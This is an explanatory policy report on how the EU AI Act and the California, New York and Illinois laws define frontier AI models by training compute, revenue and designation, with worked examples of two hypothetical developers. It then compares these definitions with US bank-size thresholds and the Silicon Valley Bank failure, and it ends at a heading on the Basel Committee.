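# Defining frontier AI for regulation: lessons from finance and export control

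## What does a legal definition of frontier AI have to do?

"Frontier AI" commonly refers to the most advanced general-purpose AI models of a given time. Since 2023, governments have begun to require the companies that build these models to test them for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents, publish safety plans and, in some proposals, submit to outside audits. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have such laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three state statutes. Legislators do not intend these requirements for every firm that uses AI, so they have to define which models or companies the requirements cover.

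A company has to know that a duty applies before the duty falls due. If a law requires safeguards during training, a test that the company can run only on the finished model comes too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that the state's governor convened, calls this the problem of "determination time". A developer can estimate a training run's computing work when it budgets for the run, but it can measure the model's abilities only once the model exists, and can learn how many people depend on the model only after release. The definition also has to be clear enough to follow. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, vagueness leads some firms to do more than the law requires out of caution and others to do too little by mistake and face penalties, and it leaves the public with weaker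 protection and more lawsuits.

California's statute, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to consider these concerns. Every year, starting no later than January 1, 2027, the department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a person can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will apply, how complicated that determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can check it. Outside checking matters because a company that alone decides whether the law covers it may wrongly exempt itself. The California working group cites an earlier New York AI policy that left the decision to the companies. Few visibly complied, and outsiders could not tell which companies had judged themselves exempt.

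### Compute, FLOP and a frontier that moves

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts by exposing the model to data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in that process. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) likens compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

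The total number of operations used in training is different from the speed at which a chip performs them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law, would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips a week, and a run of 10^26, the threshold in California, would take ten times as many chips. Specialists confuse the two quantities. A chapter on the EU law in Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of Our Time*, by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues (2026), describes the law's threshold in operations "per second", which would make it a limit on hardware.

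In the EU's wording, a general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality". It can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute went into it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most advanced level of its time, which researchers and companies usually define by comparison with other models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a model frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under either definition, the set of frontier models changes with each round of releases. Sexton named seven frontier models in May 2026 and added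 that the list changes constantly.

A statute's definition stays the same until someone amends it, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. The research group Epoch AI uses both a moving and a fixed threshold in its *Data on AI Models*: "frontier" models were in the top ten by training compute when released, while "large-scale" models were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of the largest training run would equal a fifth of the largest run's compute after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable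 models above that amount by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

The disagreement is already part of the debate over federal legislation. 24/7 Wall St. reported that in October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, publicly asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He was objecting to a draft federal bill, which he attributed to the AI company Anthropic, arguing that a threshold at that level would eventually cover much smaller startups.

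Writing a relative definition into law would make a firm's legal status depend on what its rivals release. Brundage and colleagues prefer a relative definition for research, but concede that fixed proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. A relative definition can also fail when the pace of progress changes. If progress stalled for a year, hardly any new model would outperform the year-old ones, and the Forum's category would be nearly empty, even though the models in use would be no safer than before.

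### What the line measures and whom it covers

Legislators can define frontier AI by compute, capability or function. SB 53 uses compute, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, included a capability-based definition. It covered large models that showed "high levels of performance" at tasks that could seriously endanger national security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A function-based definition depends on what a system or firm does, or on how far others rely on it. The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems work this way. Lenhart and colleagues give the example of a teacher who uses a general-purpose chatbot to evaluate students. This use may trigger the stricter rules, even though other people use the same model to plan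 holidays.

Legislators choose the test separately from the object, which is the thing the law covers once the test is met. The object can be a model, a company or a use, and legislators combine objects and tests fairly freely.

| Measure | Object covered | Test applied |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | A model | Capability at dangerous tasks |
| California's SB 53 | A company that trains frontier models | Compute, then annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
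| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | A system in a particular use | Purpose of the use |
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier | An online platform or search engine | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

SB 53 both uses a compute threshold and regulates companies, although people often argue about these approaches as though they were alternatives. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, does too. It targets the most advanced models, but its requirements would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance. What a law regulates also affects how a firm might escape it. A company covered because of one model can change the model, while one covered because of its revenue can try to rearrange its affiliates, which is presumably why SB 53 counts their revenue together.

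### Proxies and their errors

Legislators are concerned about harms such as mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Nobody can measure the probability of such an event directly from a model, so the law has to use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations* warns that stacked proxies easily drift from their purpose, and cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start targeting it.

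Any proxy will cover some things that do not pose the targeted risk (over-inclusion) and miss some that do (under-inclusion). Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Heim and Koessler note that a low compute threshold may cover too much and a high one too little. Some omissions do not depend on where the threshold is set. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field yet score poorly on general tests, and their own definition would exclude it.

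Two drafts of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, show legislators' main concern shifting from under-inclusion to over-inclusion. The May 2024 draft covered models above 10^26 operations *or* models that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test was meant to catch equally capable models that better methods might produce with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that test. The final text covered models above 10^26 operations *and* above $100 million in training cost. The cost condition excluded nothing at 2024 prices, because a run of that size already cost more than $100 million. As computing got cheaper, though, it would have exempted large runs whose cost fell below that threshold.

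### Rules, standards and designations

A line can also be more or less exact. Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) illustrates a rule with a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, where anyone who drives faster has broken the law, whatever the circumstances. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed would be a standard, because someone has to judge, usually afterwards, what was reasonable on that road in that weather. The 10^26 line is a rule, while "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks is a standard, at least until somebody specifies the tests and the scores.

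Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create because lawmakers must settle their content in advance. Standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. Few companies train frontier AI models, so the expense of judging each case is manageable, which favours a standard. But a company planning a very large training run needs to know how the law will treat it before committing the money, which favours a rule.

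A regulator can also designate firms or models as covered, case by case. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission place a model in the Act's strictest tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users. Designation removes doubt for the named firm, but other firms still have to guess who will be next. The EU also softens its compute threshold by treating it as a presumption, so a model above the threshold is covered unless its provider can show why it should not be.

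### How definitions fail

Gaming means changing a product, account or structure to fall outside a definition without reducing the risk that the definition targets. A developer games a compute threshold if it gets the same dangerous abilities from a training run just below it. If the developer instead stays below the threshold by training a weaker model, it avoids the law but also reduces the danger, and Heim and Koessler rely on this when they call compute hard to circumvent. Lenhart and colleagues report the worry that the EU threshold encourages companies to optimise models to fall below it without making them safer.

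A fixed definition becomes obsolete when changes in technology or markets leave it unsuited to its purpose, which can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. Ordinary models may come to exceed the threshold, or dangerous ones may appear below it. Sometimes the metric itself becomes unsuitable, as well as the threshold. Brundage and colleagues describe how early AI rules counted the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, just before developers began to get more of their gains from later stages and from giving models longer to work on each answer. The California working group therefore recommended that policymakers keep the power to replace a metric as well as adjust its value.

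A boundary dispute is a disagreement over whether a case falls inside the definition. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a federal energy statute that regulates "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted the phrase to include motors of up to three horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were too powerful to be small. In 2011 the court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. American courts stopped owing agencies that deference in 2024, so an agency that had to interpret "frontier model" without clear authority from Congress would have a harder time defending its interpretation in court. Numerical thresholds can also lead to disputes, because compute can be counted in different ways. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, whereas SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and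 reinforcement learning, so a model near the threshold could be covered under one method and exempt under the other.

### Why look at finance and export control

Bank supervisors and export-control officials have worked on this problem for decades. Both have to pick out a few consequential cases from a large population that keeps changing. Bank supervisors look for the handful of banks whose collapse could damage everyone else, and export-control officials look for the small share of traded goods that would help a foreign weapons programme. Both need criteria that firms can apply to themselves, and both have tried rules, standards and designations. American law subjects banks with $250 billion or more in assets to closer supervision. In the 1990s American officials limited exports of supercomputers by their speed, then had to raise the limit repeatedly as ordinary computers caught up. AI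 regulation has already borrowed from export control. Executive Order 14110 took its term "dual-use" from the control of technologies with civilian and military applications, and Lenhart and colleagues observe that it treated compute somewhat as nuclear rules treat fissile material, as a marker of where to look. They also note that a model is a file, which makes it far easier to copy and harder to track than uranium. The comparison with banks is limited because the largest training runs have grown an average of fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than a large bank normally grows.

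## Which AI models and developers do existing laws cover?

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to classify models, but the EU's main threshold is a tenth of the American one. Two hypothetical developers illustrate the difference. Both sell access to their models in Europe and across the United States. The smaller firm has annual revenue of $300 million and has trained a language model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while the larger has revenue of $2 billion and has trained one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Both firms' models start out in the EU's strictest tier for AI models, but the three state laws impose no obligations on the smaller firm.

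### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model a basic set of duties, mostly about documentation, and gives providers of models "with systemic risk" further duties about safety. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based.

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and range of tasks but gives no number, so developers could argue for a long time about whether a particular model fits. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add an "indicative criterion". A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model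 with a billion parameters takes roughly that much compute, and the Act's preamble associates that size with generality. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in its public consultation, but raised it after deciding that its example models below 10^23 FLOP, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

The Commission allows for exceptions to the criterion in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to turn lyrics into songs meets the criterion, because song lyrics count as speech, but it is not general-purpose if making music is all it can do well. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP does fall under the Act. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The two invented firms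 trained their language models with 240 and 2,000 times the compute in the criterion, so they have little room to argue that these models are not general-purpose.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the basic duties of model providers. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the representative requirement, but only if the licence is free, the parameters are public and the provider makes no money from access to the model. A licence that requires special permission once a product passes a certain number of users does not count as free. The exemption also ends when a model enters the systemic-risk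 tier.

These duties apply only if the model reaches the EU market. Selling access online, offering a download, or using the model internally for a process essential to a service for others is enough. A foreign developer can avoid the duties by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. If another company still builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider.

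### Systemic risk and the 10^25 presumption

A model belongs in the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition is relative, like the Frontier Model Forum's, and the Commission expects the required level of capability to rise over time. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, adds a fixed compute threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

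Under *Article 52*, in the same European Commission text, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The guidelines tell providers to estimate the total before a large run starts, so a provider may have to notify the Commission while the model is still in training. The provider reports its estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. The Commission accepts a margin of error of 30 percent, which would put the smaller firm's true figure between about 1.7 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the threshold. The margin matters more near the threshold, where a developer with an honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used almost 1.2 × 10^25.

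Providers must count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. If they train on synthetic data that is not public, they must also count the compute used to generate it, including for samples they discarded. They may leave out compute used for safety testing and for failed experiments that added only to the researchers' knowledge. Further training by the same provider adds to the model's total, so a model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would enter the stricter tier after another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

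In distillation, developers train a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate an existing "parent" model. The count also leaves out the compute used to train the parent. The provider must still count the compute used to run the parent to produce private training data, but that is normally far less than the compute used to train it. Distilled models can inherit much of the parent's behaviour at a fraction of the cost, according to the Center for Data Innovation, so a capable one could easily stay below 10^25 FLOP. A company that distils its own covered model may not be able to stay below the threshold this way, because the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model.

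Providers in the stricter tier must evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties by fining a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the smaller firm, 3 percent would be only $9 million, so the €15 million limit applies, while the larger firm could be fined up to $60 million. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

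The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules, has begun enforcement by sending providers formal requests for information. It sent the first requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

### Rebutting the presumption

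A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the stricter tier. The most natural argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The guidelines also strongly advise providers to describe the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will be able to use. The Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects the model's capabilities.

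A provider cannot cite good safeguards to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If a model could help someone build a weapon but reliably refuses to, the Commission still classifies it as posing systemic risk and regards the refusals as part of how the provider manages that risk. Whether the law applies therefore doesn't depend on whether the provider has done enough. If it did, a provider could escape the law by showing that it had complied, and nobody would then check whether the safeguards still worked.

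Filing an argument does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can revoke its acceptance if the information was misleading. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. It must also give reasons for the rejection.

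The smaller firm has a plausible case. By Epoch AI's estimate, its model used less than a quarter of the compute that went into Grok-3, released in February 2025. The Commission would still want to see the model's test results, because better training methods could have brought it close to the frontier despite the low compute. The larger firm, at 20 times the threshold, would have a much harder case to make.

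Article 52 describes a successful rebuttal as exceptional. That makes sense if the threshold is close enough to the frontier that most models above it are among the most advanced. Unless the Commission uses its power to raise the threshold as training runs grow, more providers will have good grounds to ask for an exemption. The Commission would then decide which models are covered mostly by applying the relative definition to each request.

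### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the stricter tier if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria it must consider, listed in Prighter's reproduction of the Act's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute or a substitute such as estimated cost or energy use, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, also mentions the model's autonomy, its access to tools, and the number of businesses and other users that rely on it.

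As enacted in 2024, the Annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Reaching that number counts in favour of designating the model for the stricter tier but, unlike passing the 10^25 threshold, does not place it there automatically. The number of business users also measures a model's reach, which compute does not. A cheap model of moderate ability could do widespread damage if thousands of companies had built it into their products and it failed in all of them at once.

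A designated provider must comply as soon as it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after any refusal, but each time it must give new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. The duties then apply from the date the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine for failing to notify. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, so a company building on a model should be able to check whether it is listed.

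### Firms that modify someone else's model

Thousands of companies adapt general-purpose models by training them further on their own data. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. Under the guidelines, it does so if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. That threshold would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the smaller firm's model and about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP for the larger firm's. Both are far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach this level and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

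It chose a fraction because further training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one. A fixed number would have covered modest changes to large models and missed extensive changes to small ones. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), points out that the rule applies only to downstream companies. A model remains the same model however much its original developer retrains it.

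A company that passes the threshold by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its modification and the data it used. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and meet all the safety duties.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold instead of a third of that compute. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This can be much stricter than the usual rule, so a modifier's legal position can depend partly on what the original developer publishes. Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP to modify the larger firm's model. If the larger firm has disclosed its compute,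 the modification falls well below a third of it and the company is not a provider. If the larger firm has disclosed nothing and the company cannot estimate the figure, the same work is about three times the substitute cutoff, and the company is a provider.

### The American line at 10^26

The American threshold of 10^26 operations dates from President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The order set it as a provisional compute threshold alongside a capability-based definition, and developers above it had to report to the federal government. State law kept the threshold after the order ended.

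Like the EU's Act, California's SB 53 starts by defining a broad class of model. *California SB 53* (2025), the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is not a rebuttable presumption, so a developer cannot exempt a model above it by showing that the model has only modest capabilities. The state also has no power to designate a dangerous model below the threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

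The duties fall on "frontier developers". A company becomes one as soon as it starts a training run for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it ever sells the model. Because the company itself must have used, or intend to use, that much compute, fine-tuning a rival's frontier model with less does not seem to make it a frontier developer, even where the EU's one-third rule would cover it.

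A frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report, much of which is basic information such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

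The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do about the results and how they protect their models from theft. In their transparency reports, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Because the test is revenue, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would have only the lighter duties.

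### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53, and New York's governor signed the act in December. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the original text combined a similar compute threshold with a minimum computing cost of $100 million and also covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language.

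Removing the cost floor widened the law, at least for the future, because the floor had the same weakness as the cost condition in California's vetoed SB 1047. Removing distilled models narrowed the law, because a model derived from a frontier model now counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. That is unlikely, since the point of distillation is to save compute. If the larger firm distilled its model into a small one with 10^24 operations, it would not have to publish a transparency report for the small model under California's wording. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report safety incidents that involve models below the threshold.

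Illinois's SB 315 uses the same scope test as California's SB 53. Unlike California, Illinois requires developers to have outside parties evaluate their models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. California's legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, and New York's dropped theirs after fierce opposition. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. The state laws therefore differ more in the duties they impose than in which developers they cover. CSIS also found that EU law addresses a broader range of risks than any of the state laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, so a safety assessment written for California would not necessarily meet EU requirements.

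### Federal proposals and voluntary review

Congress has not enacted its own definition. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, matches California's definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would vary its duties by developer size. The Trump administration wants a federal law that overrides state AI laws. If Congress agreed, its definition could become the only one that applies in the United States, which makes the dispute over a 10^25 threshold more important.

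For now, the federal government reviews new models only with the developers' consent. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then considered making review before release compulsory, CSIS reports, but the executive order that followed in June created a voluntary arrangement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A voluntary scheme doesn't need to define which models it covers, because developers choose which ones to submit. That same June, however, the government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The directive named the two models rather than setting a general threshold.

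### The two developers compared

| Law | Scope test | Smaller firm (2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, $300 million) | Larger firm (2 × 10^26 FLOP, $2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | About 10^23 FLOP for basic duties; 10^25 or designation for safety duties | Notification, basic duties and safety duties, unless a rebuttal succeeds | The same, with a weaker case for rebuttal |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | None | Transparency and incident reports, published safety framework, regular risk summaries to the state |
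| New York RAISE Act, as amended | California's language | None | Published safety framework, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | None | Published safety framework, risk assessment and mitigation, outside evaluation |
| Federal review | Developer's consent | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Under the American laws, revenue matters only after a developer has passed the compute threshold. If the smaller firm's revenue rose to $2 billion and its model stayed the same, it would still have no duties under the three states' laws. If the larger firm's revenue fell to $300 million, it would still have California's lighter duties but would no longer have to publish a safety framework, even though its model would be just as dangerous. In the EU, revenue affects the maximum fine but not whether the safety duties apply.

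The smaller firm's position in the United States may not last. If its next training run were five times as large, in line with a year's growth at the frontier, it would use 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the firm would become a frontier developer under California law as soon as the run began.

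## What happened when bank regulators drew lines by size and by score?

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, placed stricter rules on every American bank group with at least $50 billion in assets. Like the 10^26 threshold in the state AI laws, the cutoff was a single number that a company could check against its own records. These groups had to hold more capital, meaning money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. They also had to keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a run, undergo stress tests and plan for their own orderly failure. For insurers and other nonbanks, the act had regulators decide case by case which companies to designate for stricter rules.

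In 2018 Congress raised the line from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Banks with less than $100 billion were exempt from the stricter rules. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, which also supervises large banks, could decide which rules to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The American economy had grown by a little over a third in dollar terms since 2010, so a threshold that kept pace would have reached about $69 billion. Most of the increase was therefore a decision to supervise fewer banks closely rather than a correction for growth.

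In 2019, the Fed used its discretion to sort large banks into four categories, a policy known as tailoring. *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*, by bankregblog, explains that the categories depend on size and a few other measures. One is short-term wholesale funding, money that a bank borrows for brief periods from other firms and large investors, who tend to withdraw it first in a crisis.

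| Category | Banks covered | Liquidity rules |
|---|---|---|
| I | American banks of global systemic importance | Full |
| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Full |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in nonbank assets or certain other exposures | Full or reduced, depending on short-term funding |
| IV | Other banks with at least $100 billion in assets | None, unless short-term funding reaches $50 billion |

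### Banks that stop just below the line

Under the original rule, a bank with $49.9 billion in assets had a strong reason not to grow, because a little more lending would bring a set of new duties. New York Community Bancorp told investors in its annual reports that it was limiting its growth to stay under $50 billion. It ended 2018, the year Congress raised the threshold, with more than $50 billion in assets.

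Economists can look for this behaviour in the distribution of bank sizes. Without a threshold, the number of banks should fall smoothly as size increases. If banks avoid a threshold, more of them than expected have assets just below it and fewer have assets just above. This bunching also gives an estimate of what the rules cost, since a bank gives up profitable growth only if crossing the line would cost it more. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) applied this method to American banks under Dodd-Frank, which had another threshold at $10 billion. It found substantial estimated costs, but they were much lower than the banks' own estimates.

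The method needs many banks near the line, and few American banks were close to $50 billion. It would work even less well for AI, because only a handful of companies train models near 10^26 operations, and one company's decision to stay below that level could have many explanations.

Staying under the line by lending less is also different from gaming it, because the bank really is smaller. A bank that stays at $49 billion in assets this way would do slightly less damage if it failed than one at $51 billion, but it is hardly safer, and its customers lose the loans it declined to make. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the Fed measures average assets, so a bank cannot get under the line by shrinking for a day.

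Averaging means a fast-growing bank crosses the line late. If a bank's assets rise over four quarters from $70 billion to $90 billion, $110 billion and $130 billion, its average reaches $100 billion only when its actual assets are $130 billion.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew in this way, roughly tripling in size between 2019 and 2021. It was still approaching the $100 billion average in May 2021, and by the end of 2022 it had about $209 billion in assets. That size put it in Category IV, the lowest of the four categories, where several rules for larger banks did not apply.

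The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover the cash that could flow out in 30 days of stress. A companion rule requires stable funding over a year. SVB was exempt from both until its average short-term wholesale funding passed $50 billion in December 2022, according to the Federal Reserve. It failed before it had to meet reduced versions of the rules, set at 70 percent of the full requirement. Category IV banks could also leave unrealised losses on some of their bonds out of their capital figures, so a bank whose bonds had lost value could still report strong capital.

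SVB had never undergone a Fed stress test either. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* explains that the Fed tested Category IV banks only every two years, and SVB had recently joined the category.

About 94 percent of SVB's deposits exceeded the usual $250,000 insurance limit, and many belonged to technology companies backed by the same group of venture capital investors, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). Rising interest rates had also reduced the value of the bank's bonds. In March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities sales and said it needed more capital. Depositors withdrew $40 billion the next day. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed it, according to the Senate Banking Committee. Although SVB was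 in the lowest regulatory category, federal officials feared that the panic would spread to other banks, so they protected all of its depositors, including those with uninsured deposits.

The Fed's own review, published in April 2023 under Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, blamed SVB's managers and the Fed's supervisors as well as the weaker rules. According to RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review concluded that stricter requirements might not have saved SVB but would probably have made it more resilient. Under the rules in force before tailoring, SVB would have had significant shortfalls in both liquidity and capital. The consultancy FedFin (2023) adds that SVB's liquidity ratio would still not have looked very alarming, because of how the rule treats uninsured deposits.

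The stress tests had a similar weakness. In the Fed's harshest scenario for 2022, interest rates on government bonds fell, whereas SVB lost money because they rose. A lower threshold would have brought SVB into the tests sooner, but would not have tested it for rising rates. The argument that the threshold wrongly excluded SVB is therefore stronger for the capital and liquidity rules, which would have required the bank to correct its shortfalls before depositors noticed them.

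### The line or the supervisors

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current vice chair for supervision, thinks the fault lay with supervision rather than with the line. She hired a consulting firm, Starling, to review the case again, and presented its first findings in September 2026. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, a year before it failed, but that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong. It also found that tailoring did not cause the delays.

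A second interim review, which Bowman described in testimony published on November 30, gave a different account. Supervisors had taken substantial action but had not resolved the problems, because the Fed's board and its regional banks shared responsibility without clear authority, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*. SVB also had dozens of unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, according to a Federal Reserve speech, so placing it in a higher category to let supervisors raise more problems might not have helped.

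Each side has criticised the other's evidence. In remarks published in June 2023, Bowman objected that Barr's review was the work of one board member, done quickly and without contributions from the others (Federal Reserve, 2023). Senators made a similar complaint about Starling, writing that the firm had close ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 rules, and that Bowman had voted for those rules (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). According to Campbell (2026), the Fed has not released Starling's full report, and the firm's preliminary findings reassess three earlier government reviews.

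The two explanations are also hard to separate because a bank's category affected how closely the Fed examined it. SVB was in the lowest category, so it got fewer examination resources, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, part of the 2023 review. Barr's review went further and traced the supervisors' reluctance to be hard on management to the 2018 law, Fortune (2023) reported. Starling's denial concerns the delay in acting on known problems, not whether SVB would have held more capital and liquid assets under the older rules, which would have applied even if its examiners hesitated.

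The 2018 law let the Fed choose how strictly to regulate banks of SVB's size, so it did not force the Fed to treat SVB lightly. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, therefore blames decisions by the Fed's board. Discretion near a threshold corrects the threshold's errors only if the regulator uses it.

### The Basel Committee's score

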